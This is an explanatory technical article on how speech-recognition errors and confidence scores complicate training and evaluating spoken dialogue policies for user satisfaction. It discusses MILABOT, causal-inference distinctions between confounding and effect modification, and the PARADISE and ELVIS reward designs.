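# Speech-recognition errors as a confound when dialogue policies are trained for user satisfaction

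## Speech recognition, dialogue policies and learned rewards

A spoken dialogue system is a computer program that holds a conversation by voice, such as a smart-speaker assistant or a telephone line that reads out bus times. Its recogniser turns the user's speech into text, a task called automatic speech recognition (ASR), and other components work out a reply from the text. Developers can improve the replies by collecting users' ratings of past conversations and training the system to choose responses that earn high ratings. But a rating also depends on how well the recogniser transcribed what the user said. If ratings rise after training, the system may have become better at conversation, or only better at coping with its recogniser's errors. The developers of MILABOT, a University of Montreal system for small talk, faced this problem in 2017 and withheld the recogniser's confidence scores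 from the part of the system they were training.

To separate the two explanations, one has to know where recognition errors enter the system and where the ratings do.

### The path of an utterance

*Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), a thesis on systems for social conversation, divides the process from speech to reply into five steps. The recogniser transcribes the audio. A language-understanding component analyses the transcript to identify details such as the user's intent and the names of people and places. A dialogue manager selects what to say next. A generation component words the reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud.

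In the Alexa Prize, the university competition that MILABOT entered, Amazon ran the speech recogniser and synthesiser and the teams built everything in between, as Ram, Prasad and colleagues explain in *Conversational AI* (2018). For each utterance, the teams received a list of the transcripts that the recogniser ranked most likely, with a confidence score for every word, but they never received the audio.

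*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes how MILABOT handled the steps between speech recognition and speech synthesis. Suppose the system has asked for the user's favourite movie and the user answers "star wars movie". If the recogniser's confidence falls below a threshold, a fixed rule makes the system ask the user to repeat the answer. Otherwise, 22 response models (a mix of templates, search tools and neural networks) propose replies based on the conversation so far. One proposes "What did you like about the robots in that movie?", another "How does that make you feel?", and a third the dialling code for Antarctica. A few replies, such as the answer to a question about the bot's name, automatically take priority. In all other cases, a learned rule, the policy, picks one of the candidates, and the synthesiser speaks it.

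Every step after speech recognition depends on the transcript. Jung and Choi (2026) give an example, which they translate from Korean, in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*. A user asked, "What was the calendar of the Qing dynasty?", but the recogniser transcribed the question as "What was the calendar of the first dynasty?" Because the second question is also fluent, someone who had only the text would have little reason to doubt it.

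Jung and Choi also measured how much such errors affect language models' answers. They turned 1,500 written questions into synthetic speech, added noise at several levels and ran the audio through a recogniser. They then gave the transcripts to four language models, along with a passage that contained the answer, and measured overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1. One model scored 0.819 with the original text, 0.813 with transcripts of clean speech, and 0.518 under the heaviest noise, where about half the characters were wrong. All four models lost similar shares of their scores, although some started out much stronger than others. Jung and Choi conclude that the loss happens mainly at the recogniser, and that a better language model downstream recovers little of it.

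Some newer systems skip the transcript and feed audio straight into a language model. In the same study, a model of this type beat the two-stage design at every noise level, but this approach may not remove the problem. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared such models with matched two-stage systems and found one, Ultravox, almost indistinguishable from its two-stage counterpart, though another behaved quite differently. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) includes a case in which a direct-audio model correctly identified the type of request but replaced "rap" with "rock". The two-stage design also remains common because it is simple and easy to deploy.

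### Recognition quality

Recognition quality is how accurate the transcript really is. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER), which compares the transcript with a reference that a person has checked:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{insertions} + \text{deletions}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* gives an example in which the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the recogniser's output is "cat is on the big mat". The recogniser dropped one word ("the"), substituted one ("is" for "sat") and inserted one ("big"), so the word error rate is 3 ÷ 6 = 50%.

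Speech recognisers now have very low word error rates. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in November 2026, the best had a rate of 1.7%, and most of the others fell between 2% and 5%. These are averages, however, and a recogniser may be much less accurate for some users than for others. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) reports that one recogniser trained on audiobooks had an error rate of 4.6% on other audiobooks and 45.8% on recordings from US volunteers.

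The measure also counts every word alike. In its English translation, the question about the Qing dynasty has eight words and the recogniser got one wrong, for a rate of 12.5%, yet that one word changed which dynasty the question was about. Jung and Choi collected 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character. The language model answered 53% of these exactly right, against 73% of the full question set when it had the original text. (The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is rough.)

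### Recognition confidence

A dialogue system cannot compute its word error rate during a live conversation because it has no checked reference transcript. It does have the recogniser's confidence score, which Williams, Poupart and Young define in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management* as an estimate of the probability that the transcript is correct. In their example, a caller orders "a small pepperoni pizza", and the recogniser transcribes it correctly with a confidence of 0.83. Asked about the crust, the caller says "Uh just normal", which the recogniser transcribes as "large normal" with a confidence of 0.35. A traditional system accepts a transcript if its score is above a threshold and rejects it if the score is below. More elaborate systems sort scores into bands, such as low, medium and high, and may ask for confirmation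 when the score is low.

In outline, the computation goes like this. A modern recogniser builds its transcript from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step $t$ it assigns a score $s_t[v]$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores into numbers that add up to one, and the confidence in the chosen token $y_t$ is its share:

$$c(y_t) = \frac{\exp(s_t[y_t])}{\sum_v \exp(s_t[v])}$$

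In the version Jia and Van hamme use, a word's confidence is the average of its tokens' confidences. For example, a word made of two tokens with confidences 0.9 and 0.7 gets 0.8.

Other methods add a separate model to estimate confidence. Jia and Van hamme's model takes eight numbers for each token, including its score, its rank among the alternatives and the scores of the top four candidates. They trained it on transcripts in which they had marked each token right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) instead retrained OpenAI's Whisper recogniser to take in the audio and a finished transcript and output a confidence score for each word.

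Confidence scores do not always match transcription quality. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the words with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Softmax scores tend to be too high. On audiobooks, Jia and Van hamme found that token scores were off by only 1.75 percentage points on average, but by 20 points in the worst band of scores. Their added model cut these errors to 0.30 and 4.50 points. Softmax scores can also be too low, because the recogniser keeps the transcript with the best total score, which may contain a token that ranked second at its own step. Such a token cannot have a confidence above one half, even when it is correct.

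The differences between commercial products are larger. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran nine recognisers on the same 90 English recordings. Whisper, Deepgram and Google all had a mean confidence of 0.94, but their word error rates were 8%, 12% and 24% respectively. The scores were more informative within a single recogniser, where transcripts with more errors tended to have lower confidence (correlations between −0.42 and −0.88). They worked poorly for identifying individual errors. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, the scores identified between 36% and 64% of the wrong words, depending on the recogniser, and around half of the words they flagged were correct. Words that the recogniser omitted have no score. A developer who adjusts for recognition confidence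 therefore only partly adjusts for recognition quality.

### Policies, rewards and reward models

A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its next response. Developers can write one by hand, but the policies at issue here come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring a higher numerical reward. In MILABOT's version, the policy receives the dialogue history $h_t$ at each turn $t$ along with a set of candidate responses, picks one of them, $a_t$, and gets a reward $r_t$. Training aims to maximise the total over the conversation,

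$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The total matters because a response can please now and disappoint later. Serban and colleagues imagine a user who wants to talk about politics. A political joke may go down well for one turn, after which the user finds out that the system cannot debate. A short news story may please less at first but lead to factual questions that the system can answer.

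The choice of reward is up to the developer. For a system that finds restaurants or bus times, an obvious candidate is task success, that is, whether the user got the right information. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, point out that one can usually compute this only if one knows the user's goal beforehand, as with simulated users or with paid subjects who have an assigned task. Members of the public don't announce their goals in a form that a program can check, and questions at the end of the call annoy them. In small talk there may be no task to complete in the first place. Satisfaction needs no knowledge of the goal, and Ultes and colleagues add that it is the user, after all, who decides whether to go on using the system. (Their own measure of it is Interaction Quality, a five-point score from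 expert raters.)

*On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that at the end of each Alexa Prize conversation, users were asked "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" and could choose to answer on a scale from one to five stars. Each rating covered the whole conversation, good and bad turns alike. Ratings also varied greatly from person to person, according to the 2020 thesis on socialbots.

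A policy in training needs a reward far more often than that, so developers fit a reward model to past ratings and use it to predict how satisfied a user will be. MILABOT's reward model took a dialogue history and a response and predicted the score that the user would give at the end. The team fitted it by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual scores, with every turn in a conversation sharing that conversation's final score. The model's predictions can then serve as the reward. But the policy then learns to raise predicted satisfaction, and if the model attributes to a response satisfaction that really came from a clean transcript, the policy will favour that response.

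### Input to the policy and input to the reward

Recognition confidence can enter this arrangement in two places, with quite different effects.

If the policy receives the speech recognizer's confidence score as an input, it can use the score during the conversation to decide what to say. A pizza-ordering policy could learn to accept an order when the score is 0.83 and check it when the score is 0.35. Without the score, the policy must treat identical transcripts in identical conversations the same way, even if one of them is doubtful.

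Adding recognition confidence to the reward model's inputs changes the scores used in training. Suppose the same response follows the same transcript in two conversations. In one, confidence is 0.9 and the user gives four stars; in the other, confidence is 0.3 and the user gives two. Without confidence as an input, a reward model can only predict the same score for both, about three. With it, the model can predict the difference, and training need not penalize the response for the low rating. The policy can still run without confidence as an input when it talks to users, because only the training procedure uses the reward model's predictions.

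Developers can choose the inputs to the reward model and the policy separately. Ultes and colleagues gave their reward estimator several measurements from the speech recogniser, including mean confidence, while their policy chose actions from a summary of the dialogue state supplied by a different component. MILABOT's policy had 1,458 input features and its reward model had 23, and neither set included recognition confidence.

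### Confounders, mediators and effect modifiers

Recognition errors can make it harder, in more than one way, to tell whether better conversation caused a rise in ratings. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) set out the standard terms for such causal questions in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*.

A confounder is a common cause of the thing under study and the outcome. For example, age raises the risk of both Alzheimer's disease and death, which partly explains why the two are correlated. In recorded conversations, a noisy room can be a confounder. It causes transcription errors that change the system's response, and it also causes misunderstandings elsewhere in the conversation that frustrate the user. The response is then associated with low ratings that it may not have caused.

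Recognition errors are a mediator when the policy causes them and they in turn affect the user's rating. For example, a policy that asks open questions may draw long, rambling answers, which the recogniser gets wrong more often, and this lowers the user's rating. These errors are part of the policy's effect on users, so an analyst who removed their influence would measure only part of that effect.

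An effect modifier (Schuler and colleagues say "moderator") changes how large an effect is. If a drug lowers blood pressure more in women than in men, sex modifies its effect. Two policies might differ by half a star among users whose speech the recogniser transcribes well, but hardly at all among those whose speech it transcribes badly, because neither policy can do much with a poor transcript. *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* warns that a single overall estimate is misleading in such cases and recommends estimating the effect separately for each group, though this reduces statistical power.

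Researchers cannot tell from the data which of these roles a variable has. Schuler and colleagues stress that researchers must decide this beforehand, from what they know about the setting, and that the same variable can be a mediator in one study and a moderator in another. Recognition quality can have all three roles within a single dialogue system, depending on which comparison the developer is making.

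## The argument for hiding recognition confidence, and the quantity it protects

MILABOT's developers compared several training methods to find which produced the best policy for small talk, judging the policies by users' ratings of live conversations. They left recognition confidence out of every policy's inputs so that none would win merely by coping better with recognition errors. They raise two questions about user satisfaction in their report, and this choice suits one much better than the other.

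### How MILABOT chose a reply

The 22 response models that Serban and colleagues describe worked in very different ways. Alicebot matched the user's words against hand-written templates. Evibot passed the utterance to Evi, Amazon's question-answering service. Initiatorbot opened new topics with one of 40 stock phrases, such as "What did you do today?" and "Do you have pets?" Several neural networks searched old Reddit discussions for a fitting comment. BoWEscapePlan, a fallback for when the other models had nothing useful, picked from 35 all-purpose lines, including "I don't know" and "Could you repeat that again".

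A neural network called the scoring model then scored each candidate reply. In the live tests, the learned policies chose the candidate with the highest score. During training, some instead picked a candidate at random, with probabilities given by a softmax over the scores.

The scoring model's 1,458 inputs all came from text. Many were word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent word meanings, averaged over the candidate reply, the user's last utterance or the last six utterances. Others indicated which response model had proposed the candidate, whether the candidate shared words with the user's last utterance, and whether the user had used a question word such as "what". The network condensed these inputs to 500 numbers, then to 20, then to five probabilities (one for each label from "very poor" to "excellent"), and finally to a single score. It had to finish within 150 milliseconds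 because a longer delay might have annoyed users.

The team made its first policy by training this network on 199,678 labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read the last few lines of a conversation and rated four candidate replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. The team made four more policies by adjusting the same network with recorded user ratings, a reward model or simulated conversations. A sixth policy, a baseline written by hand, gave Evibot's answer if there was one and Alicebot's if there was not.

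MILABOT used recognition confidence only in a fixed rule, the same for every policy, that asked users to repeat themselves when confidence fell below a threshold. Otherwise, the policy received only the text. It could still choose BoWEscapePlan's "Could you repeat that again" when that line was among the candidates, but only on the basis of the text.

### The case for leaving confidence out

Serban and colleagues make their case in one short paragraph, which starts from the premise that recognition errors lower users' satisfaction. They had some evidence for this. When they read through the logs, they found several recognition errors in most conversations, and where errors were very frequent, the users were plainly frustrated. In a preliminary study, they also found a rank correlation of between 0.05 and 0.09 between recognition confidence and user ratings. A rank correlation is 1 when two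 measures put the conversations in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated, so this link is weak, though the team considered it important in comparison with the other factors they had looked at. It may well understate the effect of errors, since confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy. (Elsewhere they call the correlation negative, probably by mistake, as that would mean that users preferred conversations with less certain transcripts.)

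Even if all the policies received the same inputs, one might learn to use confidence scores to handle errors better than another. The hand-written baseline would have ignored the scores. The policy trained only on Mechanical Turk labels would have gained little in training from using them, because the workers judged how well a reply fitted the transcript, whether or not the transcript was right. But a policy trained on users' own ratings could have learned which replies users rate higher when confidence in the transcript is low.

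Such a policy would earn higher ratings overall. But Serban and colleagues attribute this gain to the imperfect recogniser, and don't think it shows how satisfied users would be if recognition were perfect. They therefore excluded recognition confidence from the inputs to both the scoring model and the response models. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) shorten the argument to a footnote, where they say they left the scores out to limit the effect of recognition errors on the experiments.

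The idea behind hiding recognition confidence from the policy is sound. If the recogniser never made a mistake, and its confidence scores reflected that, every utterance would have the same high score, and the score would carry no information. Hiding it therefore removes only an advantage that depends on the recogniser's mistakes.

The team claimed only that the exclusion reduces the problem, and they still called recognition errors a "substantial confounding factor" in their later experiments. All the policies still had to work from faulty transcripts, and some may have handled them better than others. The team was willing to deal with errors in other ways. After the competition, they added a response model for quotations from *Game of Thrones*, and its trigger phrases included both "john snow" and "jon snow" in case the recogniser picked the wrong spelling.

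### Two policies and two rankings

An example with invented numbers shows what the exclusion can achieve. Suppose that the recogniser transcribes 70% of conversations well and 30% badly, whichever policy is running. Policy A earns an average of 3.6 stars when recognition is good and 2.0 when it is bad. Policy B is slightly worse at conversation, but it receives recognition confidence and has learned to ask for a repetition, or to switch to a simpler question, when the score is low. It earns 3.4 stars when recognition is good and 2.8 when it is bad. Their average ratings in a live experiment would be:

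$$\text{A: } 0.7 \times 3.6 + 0.3 \times 2.0 = 3.12$$

$$\text{B: } 0.7 \times 3.4 + 0.3 \times 2.8 = 3.22$$

B wins the experiment. If every conversation were transcribed well, however, A would win by 3.6 to 3.4.

If the developers withhold recognition confidence from B, it no longer has a signal for when to be careful, and its average in badly recognised conversations falls from 2.8 to 2.0, the same as A's. Its live average falls to 0.7 × 3.4 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 2.98, so A now scores higher in the live experiment too.

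| Policy | Good recognition (70%) | Bad recognition (30%) | Live average | Average under perfect recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.12 | 3.6 |
| B with confidence | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.22 | 3.4 |
| B without confidence | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.98 | 3.4 |

The exclusion makes the live ranking match the ranking under perfect recognition, but A's live lead is still too small. It is 0.14 stars, compared with 0.20 under perfect recognition, because the two policies now tie in the 30% of conversations that go badly.

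The ranking with confidence depends on how often recognition fails. If $p$ is the share of badly recognised conversations, B's live lead over A is

$$(1-p)(3.4-3.6) + p\,(2.8-2.0) = p - 0.2.$$

So B wins if the recogniser spoils more than 20% of conversations, and A wins if it spoils fewer. Without recognition confidence, B's lead is $-0.2(1-p)$, so A wins unless the recogniser spoils every conversation.

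This result depends on B losing its whole advantage when it loses the confidence score. Suppose instead that B's questions are easier to answer in a few clear words, so that it still earns 2.5 stars in badly recognised conversations without the score. Its live average would then be 3.13, narrowly beating A. Any rating above about 2.47 in those conversations would be enough for B to win. The example also assumes that B still earns 3.4 stars when recognition is good. In practice, a policy that cannot tell good transcripts from bad ones might become more cautious with all of them and earn less than that.

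### Satisfaction now, or under perfect recognition

The argument for hiding confidence takes for granted that the developer wants to know about satisfaction under perfect recognition. With $Y_\pi$ as the rating a user would give after talking to policy $\pi$, the two quantities at stake are

$$V_{\text{present}}(\pi) = E[Y_{\pi}] \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{perfect}}(\pi) = E[Y_{\pi,0}],$$

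where $E$ stands for the average over users and the 0 means that the recogniser makes no errors. A live experiment estimates the first quantity. By that measure, B's skill with doubtful transcripts is a real improvement, because the users really are more satisfied.

Statisticians call the second kind of comparison, the difference between two policies in $V_{\text{perfect}}$, a controlled direct effect. It is the effect of a treatment when some intermediate variable is held at a fixed value for everyone. Schuler and colleagues illustrate this with a campaign to prevent burns in children, which works partly by persuading parents to turn down their water heaters. A new city ordinance will soon cap all heaters at 120°F, and officials want to know what the campaign would still achieve under the cap. The controlled direct effect is the right quantity for them. Schuler and colleagues add that it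 is of interest only in very specific situations, where somebody expects or imagines a change that would fix the variable.

For MILABOT, the corresponding change would be a much better recogniser. The team had good reason to consider this, because Amazon ran the recogniser and could replace it at any time. A policy chosen because it coped well with the old recogniser's errors might then be the wrong choice. Recognisers are now very accurate on average. MILABOT could also converse in writing, which requires no recogniser, so satisfaction without recognition errors was not purely hypothetical.

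Kuhn and colleagues found that similar confidence scores can go with very different accuracy on different recognisers, which is another reason to distrust gains that depend on those scores. A policy that has learned to be careful below 0.7 on one recogniser may be careful far too often, or too rarely, on another. Researchers who want to know which training method produces better conversation also want an answer that holds for other people's systems, and this favours the perfect-recognition target.

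However, a company that has no plans to change its recogniser should choose B over A for its current users. B gives them 0.10 stars more real satisfaction, and that gain would disappear only under conditions they will never experience.

The choice also affects some users more than others, because recognisers can be much less accurate for some groups of speakers. If the badly recognised 30% of conversations come mostly from the same people, A gives those people 2.0 stars' worth of service where B would give them 2.8, while everybody else gets 0.2 stars more from A than from B. Average satisfaction under perfect recognition is calculated as if this group had no special difficulty, so a developer who optimises for it gives no weight to how the group fares while recognition remains imperfect.

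Serban and colleagues do not settle on one target. In explaining why they fitted a reward model, they describe the ratings of real Alexa users as "what we ultimately want to optimize the system for". Those ratings came from conversations that included the existing recogniser's errors. They also write that MILABOT could very plausibly be improved significantly if both the response models and the policy used recognition confidence. The two positions are compatible if a research team hides confidence while it compares training methods, then restores it in the version it releases to the public.

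Most developers will be somewhere between the two targets. Suppose that a new recogniser is due in a few months and will spoil 10% of conversations instead of 30%. In the example, A would average 3.44 and B 3.34, so A would be better for the new recogniser, although B is better for the old one. The developer calculates this by reweighting the ratings for good and bad recognition to match the new proportions. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes the same procedure for applying a medical result to a population with a different mix of patients, and warns that it may fail if the populations also differ in unmeasured ways. Here, the new recogniser might make different kinds of mistakes, which a policy that copes well with the old ones might not handle.

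### Whether the errors are a confounder

Serban and colleagues call recognition errors a confounding factor in their live experiments. The problem they describe is not confounding in the technical sense, and the difference affects what a developer can do about it.

VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, start from a formal condition for the absence of confounding. Let $A$ be the treatment a person gets and $Y_a$ the outcome that person would have under treatment $a$. There is no confounding if

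$$Y_a \perp A,$$

which means that the outcomes people would have under each treatment are statistically independent of the treatment they actually get. In MILABOT's case, the treatment is the policy and the outcome is the rating. The system assigned each user to a policy at random at the start of the conversation. A random draw cannot depend on whether the user has a noisy kitchen or an unfamiliar accent, so the condition holds. One policy may get more of the noisy kitchens by luck, but that is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the number of users grows.

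Random assignment also means that no individual variable is a confounder, however strongly it affects the ratings. This follows from the definition that VanderWeele and Shpitser recommend after considering six. They define a confounder as a pre-treatment variable that belongs to some minimal set of variables whose adjustment removes all confounding. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would do the same. After random assignment, no adjustment is needed, so the only minimal set is the empty one, which contains no variables. Recognition errors would fail the definition even without random assignment, because they occur after the system has assigned the policy.

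Serban and colleagues describe effect modification, which *Causal Inference* calls qualitative when the effect changes direction from one group to another. In the textbook's example, a heart transplant raises the risk of death from 40% to 60% among ten women and lowers it from 60% to 40% among ten men, so it has no average effect across all twenty. The effect of using policy B instead of policy A also changes direction, from −0.2 stars when recognition is good to +0.8 when it is bad.

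According to the textbook, a treatment has no single average effect, only an average effect in a population with a particular mix of modifiers. B's lead of 0.10 stars is correct for a population in which 30% of conversations are badly recognised, but would mislead if applied to one in which none are. Researchers use the term transportability for whether a result from one setting holds in another. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, treat this problem separately from confounding. Their training data may contain hidden common causes, come from a different environment from the one where the policy will run, or both, and they use separate techniques for each problem.

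Randomisation, the standard remedy for confounding, therefore does not help here. MILABOT's developers had already randomised. With a larger experiment, they could have estimated more precisely which policy users preferred with the existing recogniser, but not which policy users would prefer with perfect recognition. In fairness to them, VanderWeele and Shpitser note that even methodologists tend to use "confounder" informally, and recognition errors do confound the comparison in the everyday sense of making it hard to interpret.

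Authors also disagree about which variables may count as effect modifiers. *Causal Inference* allows only variables that the treatment does not affect. Schuler and colleagues cite the view that a modifier may come after the treatment and may depend on it. Room noise and accent qualify under either rule, but recognition errors qualify only under the looser one, because a policy can influence how many occur.

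### Policies that cause recognition errors

When a policy influences the number of recognition errors, the errors become a mediator of its effect on user satisfaction. Serban and colleagues believed that MILABOT as a whole had this influence, because it encouraged users to talk freely. They contrasted it with another system in the competition, which opened by offering to talk about news, sports or politics and expected the user to name one of them, so the recogniser had to distinguish only a few keywords.

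The same thing could happen between two of MILABOT's own policies. When the team compared three of them on recorded conversations, Q-learning AMT, the policy trained in simulated conversations, chose Initiatorbot most often. Initiatorbot's phrases range from questions that invite a one-word answer, such as "Do you have pets?", to questions that invite a story, such as "What did you do today?" A policy that favours questions inviting a story will probably face more recognition errors than one that favours questions with one-word answers.

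Suppose a third policy, C, asks more interesting questions than A. It averages 3.8 stars when recognition is good and 2.0 when it is bad, but its questions draw longer answers, so the recogniser transcribes 40% of its conversations badly, compared with 30% of A's. C's live average is 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 3.08, just below A's 3.12. Neither policy uses recognition confidence, so hiding it changes neither average, and A still ranks above C even though C would lead by 3.8 to 3.6 with perfect recognition.

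A developer who will keep the present recogniser should count C's extra errors against it, because they come from asking open questions, but one who expects a near-perfect recogniser can treat them as a temporary handicap. Serban and colleagues suspected that recognition errors had affected some of their policies more than others, and they planned to repeat the comparison with text instead of speech.

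### Confounding in recorded conversations

True confounding can arise earlier, when developers train a policy on recorded conversations. For example, one of MILABOT's training methods used more than 5,000 rated conversations that an early version of the system had held between June 30 and July 24, 2017. That version chose each reply in response to the transcript, which depended partly on how noisy the room was. The team did not experiment on individual replies.

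Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the general problem as two equations:

$$X_t = f_X(S_t, U_t), \qquad Y_t = f_Y(S_t, X_t, U_t)$$

At step $t$, $S_t$ is what the learner can observe, $X_t$ is the recorded action and $Y_t$ is the reward that followed. $U_t$ is something the learner cannot observe, such as noise in the room. Because $U_t$ appears in both equations, the learner may credit the action with a reward that came from $U_t$.

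The same point can be written in terms of averages. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023), which deals with systems that recommend products or media, notes that if the records omit what the earlier policy based its choices on, then in general

$$E[R \mid A = a] \neq E[R \mid do(A = a)].$$

The left side is the average reward in the recorded cases where the system chose $a$. The right side is the average reward if one made the system choose $a$ every time, which is what a developer needs to know. A live experiment with random assignment measures the right side directly.

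MILABOT, for example, asked users to repeat themselves when recognition confidence fell below a threshold. Confidence tends to be low in noisy rooms, where users are also less satisfied for other reasons. In records without the confidence scores, requests to repeat would be associated with low ratings, and an analyst might conclude that users hate being asked. Some users may, but the requests would look harmful even if they always helped, because the system made them mainly in conversations that were already going badly. With the scores, the analyst could get a fairer answer by comparing conversations with similar confidence on either side of the threshold.

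The learned part of the system is less exposed to this problem. Its response models and policies chose replies from the text of the conversation, so room noise could influence their choices only through the transcript. If the early version worked the same way, a learner that fully adjusted for the text would have removed the association between the noise and the choice of reply. But the reward model received only a short numerical summary of the text. Suppose a clean transcript and a garbled one have the same summary, and the early system answered the garbled one with an all-purpose line from BoWEscapePlan. The reward model may then attribute the low rating that followed to that line rather than to the noise that caused it.

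Hiding recognition confidence can limit the influence of recognition errors, but it can also create confounding. If an earlier policy used the confidence score to choose its replies, and developers hide the score from the procedure that learns from that policy's records, the score becomes an unobserved common cause of replies and ratings.

Li and colleagues show how much damage this can do in the video game Pong. They recorded the play of an expert program with access to the whole screen. The expert tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when its opponent was stuck in a corner and could not reach it, so in the recordings shots to the centre usually won the point. They then trained new programs on the same recordings but masked the part of the screen that showed the opponent. Without the opponent's position, the recordings made a shot to the centre look like a good choice at any time.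 None of the standard methods they tried produced a program that played effectively, and programs trained on the expert's recordings did worse than programs that practised in the masked game without them.

In a spoken dialogue system, recognition confidence could confound estimates of how useful it is to ask users to repeat themselves. Suppose that an earlier policy asked only when confidence was low, and that this usually helped the conversation recover. A later policy trained on the earlier policy's records without the scores might learn to ask at the wrong times, or never to ask at all if the recovered conversations still had below-average ratings. MILABOT's learned policies largely avoided this problem if the policies before them also chose replies without the scores. Developers whose earlier policies did use confidence can keep the scores for training and withhold them from the new policy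 only when it talks to users.

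## Satisfaction rewards that include recogniser measurements

MILABOT's developers kept recognition confidence out of both the policy and the reward model. Other researchers calculated the reward partly from how well the recogniser had worked, first with PARADISE, a method from 1997, and later with Interaction Quality. A policy could therefore get a higher reward by making its users' speech easier to recognise.

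These designs are now mostly part of the history of telephone systems. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, reports that researchers use PARADISE much less than they once did, mainly as a baseline for newer methods. Many voice assistants now run on large language models, which developers usually train with reward models that score text. The older work is still useful here because its published weights and inputs show how much of the reward came from the recogniser.

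### PARADISE

Developers in the 1990s had many ways to measure a spoken dialogue system, and the measures often disagreed. *PARADISE*, by Walker, Litman and colleagues, describes two systems that gave train times. One asked the caller to confirm what it had recognised before going on, as in "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?" when the caller had said Torino. The other put its guess into the next question, as in "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?" The system that checked got more callers the right information, but its conversations were about twice as long, and nobody could say which difference mattered more.

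PARADISE settles such questions by asking users how satisfied they are and fitting a linear regression to their answers:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ is task success and each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of turns or of utterances spent on repairing a mistake. The regression finds the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that best predict satisfaction. The function $\mathcal{N}$ subtracts a measure's average and divides by its standard deviation, which puts all the measures on the same scale and makes their weights comparable. Task success is corrected for luck:

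$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

where $P(A)$ is the share of details, such as cities and times, that came through correctly and $P(E)$ is the share one would expect by chance. If 95% were correct and chance alone would give 50%, $\kappa$ would be 0.9.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with 16 invented conversations. The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The system that checks everything has higher average task success (0.83 against 0.66), but it needs so many more repairs that it scores −0.44 overall, against 0.44 for the other system. The equation includes no direct measure of the recogniser's performance, but recognition errors still affect the result because callers mostly need repairs when the system has misheard them.

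Once developers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction from measurements of each conversation and stop giving users questionnaires. This makes the equation usable as a reward. The paper warns, however, that an equation fitted to one system may not hold for other systems or tasks.

### The ELVIS email system

Researchers at AT&T used PARADISE to train ELVIS (Email Voice Interactive System), which read people their email over the telephone. ELVIS could either use system initiative or mixed initiative. With system initiative, it led the user through narrow questions about whether to read or summarise, whether to select messages by sender or subject, and then which sender. With mixed initiative, it said "I've got your mail" and waited for a request such as "Read me my messages from Kim."

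Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used 219 conversations with 73 people. ELVIS chose at random between the two kinds of initiative, and among several ways of reading and summarising messages. After each conversation, the user answered nine questions, and the answers added up to a satisfaction score between 8 and 40. The regression gave

$$\text{Performance} = 0.27\,\text{Comp} + 0.54\,\text{MRS} - 0.09\,\text{BargeIn} + 0.15\,\text{Reject},$$

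with every measure on the common scale. Comp is whether the user believed they had completed the task, MRS is the mean recognition score, BargeIn is how often the user interrupted, and Reject is how often ELVIS said it had not understood. Recognition has twice the weight of completing the task. Together, the four measures explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction.

The recognition score measures recognition quality, not confidence. The researchers compared recordings with the recogniser's output by hand and counted how many concepts ELVIS had recognised correctly. "Read my messages from Kim" contains two concepts, so if ELVIS recognised only "Read", the score would be 0.5. The positive weight on rejections looks odd because it means that, among conversations with equal recognition scores, those with more rejections had slightly happier users. Perhaps people would rather repeat themselves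 than have ELVIS act on a mistake. But the recognition score also took rejections into account, so it is hard to separate their effects.

Walker applied the equation to each conversation and used the result as the reward given at the end. Walker then used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each choice in each situation, to find the best policy, which was system initiative. Walker, Fromer and Narayanan had reached the same result in *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* in 1998, with a slightly different equation that weighted recognition at 0.47, completion at 0.21 and elapsed time at −0.15. After 108 conversations, they estimated the value of system initiative at 0.249 and mixed initiative at −0.174.

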